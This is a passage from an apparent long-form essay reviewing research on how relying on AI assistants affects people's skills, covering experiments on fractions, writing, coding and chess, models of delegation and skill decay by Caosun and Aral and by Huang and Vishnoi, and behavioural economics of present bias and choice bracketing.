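| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
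| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention test, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore probably kept weak participants like those removed from the other group.

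In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points (d = 0.20), down from 17 but still statistically significant (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.239). The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions. The reading experiment used a similar check and found a wider gap of 13 points and a significant difference in skipping, but it had far fewer participants.

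These adults probably hadn't forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just done 11 practice problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they had warmed up. The AI group had done much less of that work, and some may have been annoyed to lose the help. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting quick answers also makes people expect tasks to take less time, so unaided work feels harder afterwards. If so, each use of AI would make people more likely to use it again. But the researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

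At the end of the second experiment, the participants with AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems they later faced without AI and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the people who never had AI. The harm seems to have come from asking for answers rather than hints.

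Here too, though, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 who said they had ignored it did the same problems as the comparison group, also unaided, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, against the comparison group's 77%. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably already better at fractions or keener to do well. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints. All these groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, which is little basis for predicting who will solve harder ones.

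### Charging for help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, influenced how much people used help with logic puzzles by setting its price. The 124 adults in the analysis had to put six objects in order according to five rules. They solved puzzles unaided, then worked for 20 minutes in which some of them could buy help, and finally solved more puzzles unaided. Each request revealed the place of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that was always correct.

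Participants earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved. One group paid 1.5 cents per request for help and made 6.7 requests on average, while another paid 2.7 cents and made 3.3. A third group had no help.

All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with more expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if help replaces learning, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passes only a lenient statistical test, as does the effect of price on the number of requests. All three groups were equally accurate by the end, but they differed more clearly in speed. In the last phase, people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without help and 87 for those who had paid more.

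Wu and colleagues also measured how long each person worked on a puzzle before asking for help. People who spent more of their time working alone improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. For an otherwise average person, spending one more of the 20 minutes working alone was associated with answers that were 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. This is only a correlation, because participants chose when to ask for help, and the uncertainty range extends almost to zero. If the effect is real, someone who makes a serious attempt before asking can ask fairly often and still learn.

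### Essays and cover letters

The best-known study of AI and writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), offers little evidence about writing skill. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while sensors recorded electrical activity in their brains. Eighteen used an AI chatbot, 18 a search engine and 18 no tools. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used AI wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used AI.

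The AI users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them accurately. When AI users wrote without help in the fourth session, some connectivity measures remained low. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up as people rely on AI.

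Someone who can't quote an essay that AI largely wrote has not necessarily become a worse writer. As Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coach not crutch*, the study did not test writing skill without AI.

Its statistics are also fragile. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, the essay study, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, roughly three times as many as it had. Some comparisons by essay topic involved only two to four essays per group. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. And the search-engine users quoted their essays as well as the people without tools, which is odd if debt grows with the amount of outside help. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or weaker motivation, and they see no strong evidence that AI harmed performance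 itself. Other scientists also warned against reading too much into such a small experiment, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

Lira and colleagues found that practising with AI improved people's unaided writing. In one experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "Less is more" and "Make reading easy". One group then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to those principles. A second group practised alone, and a third did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

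The people who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone and reported less effort, but they wrote better letters in the unaided test (d = 0.38). The advantage was just as large the next day (d = 0.41), when 87% of participants returned for another such test. When separate raters chose which of two applicants to interview, they picked the AI group's letters 54% of the time and the solo group's 50%, a modest practical difference.

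A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no better than those who had not practised at all, perhaps because nobody had told them what they were doing wrong. A further experiment with 2,997 people therefore compared the AI tool with stronger alternatives. Everyone wrote a letter and revised it the next day with the AI tool, Google, or personal feedback from one of 49 professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average. In the unaided test that followed, the AI group did better than the Google group (d = 0.46) and, by a smaller margin, the editor group (d = 0.20). Raters were equally willing to interview applicants from the AI and editor groups.

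In the last experiment, some participants did no further practice and only read a letter that the AI tool had revised. They improved as much as people who had practised with the tool, so the benefit apparently came from seeing a good example.

This differs from the analyst's habit. The participants had just had a lesson in what to look for, and the test marked them on the same five principles. They were also revising a letter whose content already existed. The analyst's hardest work is deciding which change in the claims matters, and a well-edited draft might not show her how to do that.

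### When the assistant stops working

In one customer service study, workers kept what they had gained with AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied call-centre workers and found that an AI assistant raised productivity most among novices and less skilled workers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived.

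An outage resembles the removal phase of a test, but has the advantage that nobody prepares for it. If the workers had only been passing on the AI's words, they should have slowed to their old speed or below it. They may have learned good ways to handle common problems by seeing them often, much as Lira's participants learned from revised letters. But an outage shows performance only over a short time, and speed is only part of good service. The workers had also gained ordinary experience since the assistant arrived, which could explain some of the improvement.

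Other workers have kept much less. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science tasks with AI, but lost their new abilities when they lost the AI. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Unlike a customer service worker, who sees a reply that she could have written and may well reuse, a consultant who receives a working statistical program may have no idea why it works.

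### Why some uses did harm and others did not

Much of the variation is consistent with people learning the parts of a task they think through themselves. The best support comes from the Turkish school, because the researchers decided which students got answers and which got hints. The patterns among Shen and Tamkin's developers, the hint-seekers in Liu's experiment and the time people spent alone on Wu's puzzles also fit this explanation, but participants in those studies chose how to use the help.

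People also find it hard to limit their use of AI when help is always available. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study of chess clubs by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those whose tutor controlled when they got help improved by 64%. The students over-relied on AI even when they understood that it was slowing their progress. The study compared two ways of giving help, so it does not show that either was worse than no AI. But it suggests that a "hints only" rule will be easier to keep if the software enforces it.

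Making people think can also help at work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write two short documents with AI. For the first document, half had to set out their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. This half wrote better documents and remembered the topics better three days later, although they rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. Everyone used AI for the second document too, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became a better unaided writer.

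It is less clear when in a task people need to do their own thinking. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting AI made the largest gains on a later unaided task. But in a randomised trial described in the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who used AI early in a legal assignment did better later, after losing access to it. Perhaps AI gave them an overview that made their own reasoning more productive. A person can start from an AI summary and still do the hard part, or write the first paragraph alone and then delegate everything that requires thought.

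Inexperience can make using AI either more harmful or more helpful to learning. Beginners risk never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, and even an experienced person can be a beginner at a particular skill. Some developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had been programming for seven years or more, but those who used AI still scored lower on average, because Trio was new to all of them. Beginners also have the most to learn from good examples, however, and the less skilled call-centre workers seem to have learned this way.

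Yao summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI. It appears to be the trial registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, in which raters marked the work without knowing who had used AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI taught some of the juniors and did the work for others. A manager who looks only at a team's average can therefore miss both learning and never-skilling.

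Expertise may not protect people from relying on AI too much. INSEAD Knowledge reports that both beginners and advanced players did so in what appears to be the same chess study. The most motivated students also learned less when they could ask for help at will.

The effect on skill also depends on whether the AI's output shows how to produce it. Someone reading a revised cover letter can see that the sentences are shorter and the main point comes first, and can do the same in the next letter. The answer to a fraction problem doesn't show the method. Code is in between, since anyone can read it but the reasons for it may not be visible. This probably explains part of the contrast between Lira's results and those from mathematics and programming. But even a good example doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. Students could get worked solutions from plain GPT-4, and they still did worse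 on the exam.

### Minutes and weeks compared with years

Most of these trials measured learning over minutes or weeks rather than experts' loss of skill over years. Liu's participants used AI for a few minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's developers used it for about half an hour. Lira and colleagues waited one day before their final test. The Turkish students had four sessions over a term, and the chess and patent studies lasted three months. Even the participants with long careers were mostly learning something new or refreshing something simple. The trials therefore apply more to the analyst's new colleague than to the analyst, who already knows how to write a claims report. The colonoscopy study is closer to her situation, though it had no comparison group.

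Yao's own research covers a longer period but lacks random assignment. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who scored one standard deviation higher on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

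The pattern was different among users who had also reached two elite contests that ban AI and supervise finalists in person. Their practice style had no clear association with rating gains. In the university contest, recent entrants whose practice had shifted most towards the AI-like style tended to do better. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who had used it to support their practice and kept out those who had used it as a substitute for practice. That is plausible, but a programmer who is improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the signs of AI-like practice may partly measure skill.

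Liu and colleagues do not establish how the loss changes with repeated use. It may build up with each session, or it may level off once people have adjusted to working with AI and without it. A gap of 6 percentage points after a quarter of an hour with AI therefore does not imply a gap of 60 points after ten such sessions. Any estimate of how much skill people lose through daily use has to assume one pattern or another.

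## How to calculate what a repeated habit costs

Several researchers have written such assumptions as equations to calculate the effects of a habit over decades instead of minutes. None of their models uses measurements of how fast people lose skill by relying on AI, so the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The models show how a habit can raise output for years and still end in a loss, and what someone would have to measure to tell whether it will.

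### What a day of delegation costs later

Caosun and Aral consider a worker who hands a share u of her work to AI. If S is her skill, her output at any moment is

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term comes from the work she still does alone, and the second from the work she delegates. In the second term, α is what the AI contributes regardless of her skill, and βS is what her skill adds to the AI's work, for example through better instructions or corrections. The γ term lowers the return as u grows, which makes sense if people hand over the most suitable tasks first.

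Her skill depends on how much work she keeps:

yearly change in skill = κ × [full skill × (1 − u) − S]

Practice builds skill, and delegation lets it decay. If a person keeps delegating a quarter of her work, her skill settles at three quarters of its full level. The parameter κ determines how quickly she reaches this steady state.

The model also needs a discount rate, δ, which is how fast her concern for later output falls with delay. At δ = 0.1, she cares about half as much about output seven years away as about output today.

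Suppose that full skill is 1, κ is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and γ is 1. Let β also be 1, which means that her skill adds as much to delegated work as to her own. Output then simplifies to S + αu − u². Let α be 1. Without AI, she produces 1 unit a year.

Now suppose she delegates one extra day's work. With 250 working days in a year, this lowers her skill by 0.3/250, or 0.0012. The next day she produces 0.12% less than she would have, as if she had lost 35 seconds of an eight-hour day. The deficit shrinks by about a quarter each year as she practises, but over all the following years it adds up to a full day's output. Discounting reduces this to three quarters of a day:

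later output lost per unit of delegation = κ / (κ + δ) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

A loss of 35 seconds is too small to notice, and the three quarters of a day are never lost all at once. Kewenig and colleagues add that workers may not notice they are offloading.

The first small piece of work she delegates gains her 1 for every 0.75 she loses, so she should delegate something. Each further piece gains her less: when she already delegates a share u of her work, the gain from delegating a little more is 1 − 2u. She should stop when this falls to 0.75, which happens at u = 0.125, or 12.5% of her work.

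| Years since she began | Skill | Output (1 without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.109 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 1.053 |
| 7 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.991 |
| Steady state | 0.875 | 0.984 |

Her output jumps 11% at the start, because she has the AI's help and still has all her old skill. It falls below its old level after about seven years and eventually settles 1.6% below that level. Anyone who compared her output before she started delegating with her output a year later would conclude that delegating had worked.

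The result depends heavily on α. Below 0.75, the AI adds too little to be worth using. Between 0.75 and 1.25, using it is her best choice, but she ends up producing less than she did without it. Above 1.25, her output stays higher permanently, even though she still loses skill.

### A loss she accepts and a loss her manager chooses

At α = 1 the worker is better off using AI. The early gains are large and the later loss is small, so she values the whole stream of output at 10.16, compared with 10 without AI. Even if she cared equally about every year, her total output would stay above what she would have produced without AI until about year 27, by which time she might have retired. Caosun and Aral point out that warning people about lost skill will not stop this kind of decline, since someone who foresees it perfectly would still choose it.

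The outcome changes if somebody else decides how much she delegates. A manager who expects to move on in about three years has less reason to care what she can do in ten. Caosun and Aral represent this with a discount rate of 0.33. In the worked example, the manager would have her delegate 26% of her work:

| Who decides | Share delegated | Output at first | Output in the end | Value to the worker |
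|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The worker | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| A manager with a three-year horizon | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| Someone who ignores the future | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

Under the manager's choice, she is slightly worse off than she would be without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap, in which a worker loses, over her working life and by her own discount rate, from AI that somebody else has her use. Here the trap begins when the manager sets delegation above 25%, twice the level the worker would choose. A production target that she can meet only with AI has the same effect as an order to delegate.

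The loss of 0.03 out of 10 is tiny, so a somewhat impatient manager does little harm in this example. The last row is more worrying. A worker can also ignore the future herself, out of temptation or because her promotion depends on this quarter's results, in which case nobody else would be to blame.

She may fall into the trap even with a patient manager if her skill is worth something to her outside the job. It may help her find another employer, or she may like being good at the work. Caosun and Aral add a term for this private value, which the firm ignores. In the worked example, she loses overall if the private value of a unit of skill is more than a sixth of its value in her job.

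Two workers with the same AI system can also end up with very different levels of skill. If β is well below 1, skill adds little to delegated work, so AI helps the least skilled most. They delegate heavily and lose skill, which gives them even more reason to delegate. Skilled workers hardly use the system and keep improving. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, full skill is 5, and workers who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill while those who start above it reach 5. The equations give this threshold for workers who ignore future skill completely, so it should be lower for those who plan ahead.

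### When reliance grows with each success

Few people work out an ideal share of their work to delegate. They try AI, see how it does, and use it more if it does well. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who behaves this way. Skill runs from 0 to 1, the AI has a skill on the same scale, and the error in a piece of work is (1 − skill)². The learner faces many similar tasks and delegates a share of them. Two rules drive the model:

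change in skill = skill × (1 − skill) × [(1 − delegation) × (1 − skill) − decay × delegation × skill]

change in delegation = speed × delegation × (1 − delegation) × [(1 − skill)² − (1 − AI skill)²]

In the first rule, the learner gains skill from tasks she does herself and loses it when she delegates. In the second, she delegates more when her error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller. The factors in front of the square brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

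Suppose first that a teacher fixes the share of delegation and the learner cannot change it. Only the first rule then matters, and her skill has a single steady state:

(1 − delegation) / (1 − delegation + decay × delegation)

With decay set to 2, as in Huang and Vishnoi's standard example, a learner who always delegates 30% settles at a skill of 0.54, whether they start out weak or strong.

When a learner adjusts how much she delegates based on results, there are two possible steady states: she reaches full skill and stops delegating, or she delegates everything and has no skill left. Suppose the AI system has a skill of 0.5, the speed is 3, and the learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks. If she kept delegating 30%, her skill would rise to 0.54. But if she responds to the AI's better results, she delegates more and more, and her skill falls to zero.

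A learner who starts on the good side of the line does better than she would under the fixed rule. If the same person began by delegating 20%, she would still practise enough to become better than the AI. That would lead her to delegate less, practise more and eventually reach full skill.

The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve. It passes through the point where the learner is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates just enough to stop improving, which is 33% in this example. For starting skills between about 0.3 and 0.8, the boundary lies close to

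delegation = 0.33 + 0.96 × (skill − 0.5)

Below that range it bends towards zero. Solving the model numerically gives these limits:

| Starting skill | Most she can delegate at first and still reach full skill |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 7% |
| 0.4 | about 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | about 62% |

The novice can safely delegate so little because she must overtake the AI before her growing reliance on it leaves her too little practice to do so. She starts further behind than an expert, and the large gap between her work and the AI's makes her reliance grow faster. In the insurance company example, the new colleague could fail to recover from a level of delegation that an experienced analyst would recover from. The analyst is also at risk, because she has delegated every report for a year, and no starting skill short of perfect protects someone who delegates nearly everything.

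A better AI system makes it harder for a learner to reach full skill. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the limit for a learner with a skill of 0.4 drops from 24% to about 5%. She also has to improve more before her own results give her any reason to delegate less. If the AI keeps improving while she learns, she can end up over the limit even if she was on course for full skill.

At first, the learner who ends up with no skill appears to be doing well. With a skill of 0.4 and 30% delegation, her average error starts at 0.33, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that such an advantage always ends, no later than the point where she would have overtaken the AI by working alone. In the long run her error is 0.25, the same as the AI's, while the learner who never used AI makes no errors.

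### How better AI can lower output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which people choose how hard to work instead of how much to delegate. Better AI lets them reach a good result with less effort, so they put in less. Effort also raises a person from one level of skill to the next, while skill decays at a constant rate.

In this version of the model, better AI never lowers output at a given skill level, but it can lower the average because fewer people become skilled. Suppose that 60% of workers are skilled and produce 12 each, while the rest produce 8. The average is 10.4. A better AI system then raises skilled workers' output to 13, but people make less effort and only 30% are skilled in the long run. The average falls to 9.5, even though output hasn't fallen at either skill level. Statisticians call this kind of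 reversal Simpson's paradox.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for a suitable production function, but this gives little indication of how large it usually is. Their more useful finding is that the paradox arises only when skills decay quickly. It is therefore unlikely for basic skills that people hardly forget, but plausible for a newly learned programming library.

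In a second paradox, improving an AI system can lower average output without any loss of skill. Suppose the system fails one time in ten, and its developer improves the other nine results without making failures rarer. People then put less effort into every task, because they decide how hard to work before they know whether the AI has succeeded. When it fails, there is less human work to fall back on. Whether average output falls depends on how sharply the value of extra effort declines as results improve. Someone who saw a team's results worsen after an upgrade might blame deskilling when the team had only become less careful. In that case, the unaided test would show no loss of skill, and the remedy would be better checking.

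### Which assumptions decide the result

Caosun and Aral's model assumes that a worker learns nothing from the tasks she delegates. This assumption matters more than any other, and a small change to it removes the long-run loss in the worked example. If she learns more than one fifth as much from a delegated task as she would from doing it alone, her output stays above 1 for good. If she learns half as much, she does best to delegate 31% of her work, and her output settles at about 1.06.

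The cover-letter trials suggest that people can learn that much from AI output, but the Turkish school trial suggests that they often don't. The assumption also fits calculators badly. Besides the pooled results already described, Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved pupils' skills. They consider it an open question whether generative AI will do the same.

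Learning from AI changes Huang and Vishnoi's result less. There are still two outcomes, but the lower one is now above zero. Someone who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill if she learns from its output as strongly as she forgets through lack of practice. A person who starts out better than the AI can even get worse by copying it.

Both models cover one kind of skill, or a few related ones, and leave out new skills that people gain by using AI. Caosun and Aral give the example of a programmer who loses fluency in a language but gets better at system design or at evaluating AI output. In the worked example, the long-run loss is only 1.6% of output, so any lasting new skill worth more than that would outweigh it. The new skill should count only if it comes from the habit, not if the analyst would have learned to design better reports anyway.

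The speed of the loss is also a guess. If κ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, as in a job where expertise takes about a decade to build, the worker would do best to delegate 25%. Her output would stay above its old level for 14 years and then settle at 0.94. So when a skill changes more slowly, the loss is larger and takes longer to appear.

The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such a guess could be far off. At κ = 0.3 a year, even doctors who delegated everything for three months would lose only about 7% of their skill. But the study's doctors used AI for roughly half of their procedures, and their unaided detection rate fell by a fifth. Either this skill fades much faster than in the model, or most of the fall had another cause.

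The model assumes that skill is lost and recovered at equal rates, with half of any gap in skill closing in 2.3 years. If skill returned at half that speed, someone at full skill who delegated for a single day would lose 1.2 days of later output instead of 0.75. In the worked example, delegating even that one day would no longer be worthwhile.

Caosun and Aral compared their model with nine existing experiments. They used ratings of how much judgement each occupation requires as a stand-in for β, and could then separate studies in which AI helped weaker workers most from those in which it helped stronger ones. This supports dividing AI's contribution into α and β, but it doesn't test the predicted loss of skill, and they had no measure of α. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as a guide to the kinds of outcome that are possible, not as a calibrated account of how people behave.

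Their second rule assumes that the learner can compare her own work with the AI's, which is hard for someone who rarely works unaided. If she overrates the AI, the region that leads to no skill grows. There is some reason to expect her to overrate it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which AI help made tasks feel shorter because they took less effort. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Margondai and colleagues cite, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it.

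The learner also cannot tell in advance which tasks the AI does badly, so she ends up delegating all of them if the AI is better on average. A real person might keep the tasks the AI often fails at and get some practice from them, so the fall to zero is probably too extreme. The learner also does not look ahead. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a penalty to each delegated task, to represent the skill she gives up, moves the boundary in her favour. For the learner with a skill of 0.4, whose error is 0.36 compared with the AI's 0.25, a penalty of 0.11 is enough to remove her incentive to delegate more.

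Finally, Caosun and Aral model a single worker, but companies replace experienced staff with people they have trained. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) extends their model to a firm with junior and senior staff, where AI gradually covers more of the work. Juniors can become seniors only by practising tasks the AI does not yet cover, and there are fewer of those each year.

In the extension's main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, because the seniors it already has can do the remaining work. After that there are too few seniors, and the firm fails to do 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates are less precise than they look, because they depend on how quickly AI absorbs knowledge that experts have never written down, and Catrinescu says that nobody has measured this rate. Catrinescu also worked from the April 2026 version of Caosun and Aral's paper,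 which they have since revised. Still, the delay is plausible in any firm whose current experts learned their jobs before AI, so a decade of good results would not prove that a firm was still training their successors.

### When delegating everything is better

Letting a skill go is sometimes the right choice. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who delegates everything ends up with no skill and produces α − γ. If this is more than she produced at full skill without AI, full delegation is permanently better than working alone. With the earlier settings but an α of 3, her best choice is to delegate everything, and her output settles at 2, twice what it was before. Caosun and Aral suggest data entry and standard letters as examples. They put entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts among the jobs where people gain at first and lose later. These examples illustrate the categories and are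 not findings about the jobs.

Full delegation can be the best choice even if it brings no long-run gain. Suppose γ is 0.15, so that the AI is nearly as useful on the last task as on the first, and α is 1.1. Delegating everything nearly doubles output at first, to 1.95, while the worker still has her skill. Output then falls to 0.95, slightly below where it started. Someone with a discount rate of 0.1 would still delegate everything, but a company that expected the first year's results to continue would be disappointed.

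Huang and Vishnoi's model assumes that practice eventually makes anyone perfect, so a learner who kept practising would overtake any AI, and full delegation is never better in the long run. This explains why better AI looks like a growing danger in their model, while in Caosun and Aral's model a large enough α makes the lost skill irrelevant. Which model is closer to the truth for a given task depends on whether a well-practised person can still do it better than AI. Nobody can do long division better than AI, and for some kinds of writing and analysis the answer may change within a year or two.

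In both models the AI is always available, so anyone deciding that a skill is no longer worth keeping should first subtract the expected loss from times when the AI is unavailable from the benefit of delegating. The analyst should also compare the AI's reports with the ones she wrote at her best. If she compared them with what she can write unaided now, the skill she has already lost would count in favour of delegating more.

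## Why "just this once" is a poor guide

The models in the last section start from a level of delegation, or a rule for changing it, and work out where it leads. The analyst never chose a level. She decided about one report at a time, and each time she had a reason. Written out, her reasoning goes like this:

1. Delegating this report will save me an hour.
2. Missing the practice of one report will hardly affect my skill.
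3. So I should delegate this report.

Both premises can be true every month, and she can still end up worse off. In Caosun and Aral's model, the worker's daily losses were too small to notice but added up over the years. Once she delegated more than an eighth of her work, each further piece she delegated did her more harm than good.

The argument includes everything the analyst gains from delegating a report but only the first small part of what she loses. Delegating a little can still be worth it, as it was for that worker. In such a case the excuse is sound as long as "just this once" is true, so it matters how today's choice is related to next month's.

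### Why the same reason comes back

Present bias may explain why an analyst delegates today's report but intends to write next month's herself. It is the tendency to give whatever happens now extra weight compared with everything later. Suppose that writing a report takes her 60 minutes of effort and that the practice will save her 80 minutes in later years, but she gives anything in the future only 70% of its weight. Today she compares 60 minutes of effort with a benefit that feels like 56, so she delegates. When she thinks about next month's report, the effort is in the future too, so she compares 42 with 56 and sincerely intends to write it. A month later, the effort counts as the full 60 minutes, and she delegates again.

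The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that present bias can make people put off tasks that are burdensome now but beneficial later. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) note this in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, a paper on AI and self-control.

Psychologists have found a smoother version of the same pattern. According to Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, experiments with people and animals suggest that the value of a reward falls with delay roughly as follows:

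value = value with no delay / (1 + constant × delay)

This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds as a reward comes close. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, has argued that most people would take $100 now over $200 in three years, but would not take $100 in six years over $200 in nine. The formula gives this result with a constant of 0.5 a year. The $200 in three years is worth $80 today, which is less than $100 in hand. When both sums are six years further off, the $100 is worth $25 and the $200 about $36. Someone who discounted the future by a fixed percentage a year would never switch just because time had passed.

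People also seem to expect to make better choices than they do. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) told 66 women that they could choose a magazine this week and another next week. Of those asked to predict next week's choice, 67% named a serious magazine such as *The Economist*, but only 36% of those who made the second choice picked one. When the analyst says "just this once", she is making a similar prediction about next month.

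### Judging one choice or the whole series

Someone who looked at a year of reports together might decide differently. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) distinguish narrow bracketing, making each choice in isolation, from broad bracketing, weighing the consequences of all the choices together. They conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better results, but that people often fail to do it even when they easily could. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) classed 73% of the people in their experiments as narrow bracketers and 14% as broad ones.

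Considering many choices together, called broad bracketing, makes small harms easier to see. The pleasure of one cigarette easily outweighs its harm, but a smoker who considers a pack a day for a year may conclude otherwise.

Bundling choices can also make people more patient, because of the shape of the hyperbolic discounting curve. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) gives the example of a person whose discounting constant is 0.003 a day. She values $1,000 in a year at about $477, so she takes $500 now. Suppose she must instead choose between three yearly payments of $500 starting today and three yearly payments of $1,000 starting in a year. Only the first $500 is immediate, so the smaller payments are worth about $895 to her in total. The larger ones are worth about $1,024, so she waits.

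Stein and Madden then tested this on 252 American adults, using imaginary money. They kept the totals at $500 and $1,000 but split them into one, three or nine payments. On average, people were willing to wait 8.75 months for the larger sum when it came as a single payment, 14.56 months for each of three payments, and 23.51 months for each of nine.

The analyst is in a different position, because nothing she decides today settles next month's report. An experiment by Kirby and Guastello, which Bénabou and Tirole (2004) describe in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, comes closer. For each student, the researchers found two sums of money that produced a change of mind. The student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger if both were ten days further off. They then offered the same choice five times, ten days apart:

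| How the researchers presented the five choices | Switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| Free to choose differently each time | 33% |
| Also free, but told that today's choice best indicated the later ones | 46% |
| One choice settled all five | 84% |

A third of the students became more patient just from knowing that the choice would come again. Suggesting to them that today's choice predicted the others may have helped further, but the sample was too small to be sure. In three of the four such experiments covered in the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, grouping choices made people more patient. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that grouping had a bigger effect on how cigarette smokers weighed later losses than on how they weighed later gains. This is relevant because a lost skill is a later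 loss.

Khan and Dhar found the opposite effect. They asked 80 students to choose a free film rental, either serious or light. Of the students who thought this was their only choice, 57.5% took a light film, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again the following week. The second group seem to have felt freer to indulge because they knew they had another choice coming.

A further experiment offered 160 women a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt, and varied what they expected the next week:

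| What participants expected next week | Chose the cookie today |
|---|---|
| They knew of no further choice | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
| A yogurt, with no choice | 90% |
| A cookie, with no choice | 42.5% |

The women who could choose again behaved somewhat like those who knew they would get a yogurt. They apparently assumed they would be good next time. But they had no more reason than the magazine readers to expect a virtuous choice the following week.

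Good self-control did not protect people from this effect. In another of Khan and Dhar's experiments, students could take 100 rupees at once or 175 rupees two weeks later. Students who scored low on self-control mostly took the money at once, whether or not they expected a second choice. Among those who scored high, 21% took the money at once when they knew of only one choice, and 64% did when they expected another. These were small experiments, mostly with students and small treats, so the exact percentages mean little. But the result suggests that a conscientious analyst may be especially prone to delegating a report because she expects to write the next one herself.

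The two sets of results are consistent if people differ in how they think the choices are linked. In a final test, Khan and Dhar told some participants that their choice today was the best guide to what they would choose next week. The share choosing the cookie fell from 90% to 53%, close to the 47% among people who knew of only one choice. So remembering that there will be another report next month helps the analyst only if she believes she will probably treat it as she treats this one.

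### When a lapse becomes a precedent

Ainslie thinks that willpower consists largely of this belief. On his account, a person cannot bind her future self, but she can predict what she will do later from what she does now. If the analyst writes today's report despite the deadline, she has grounds to expect that she will write the later ones too, and their combined benefit becomes part of her reason to write this one. If she delegates it, she becomes less confident that she will write the later ones, and so loses some of her reason to make an effort next time.

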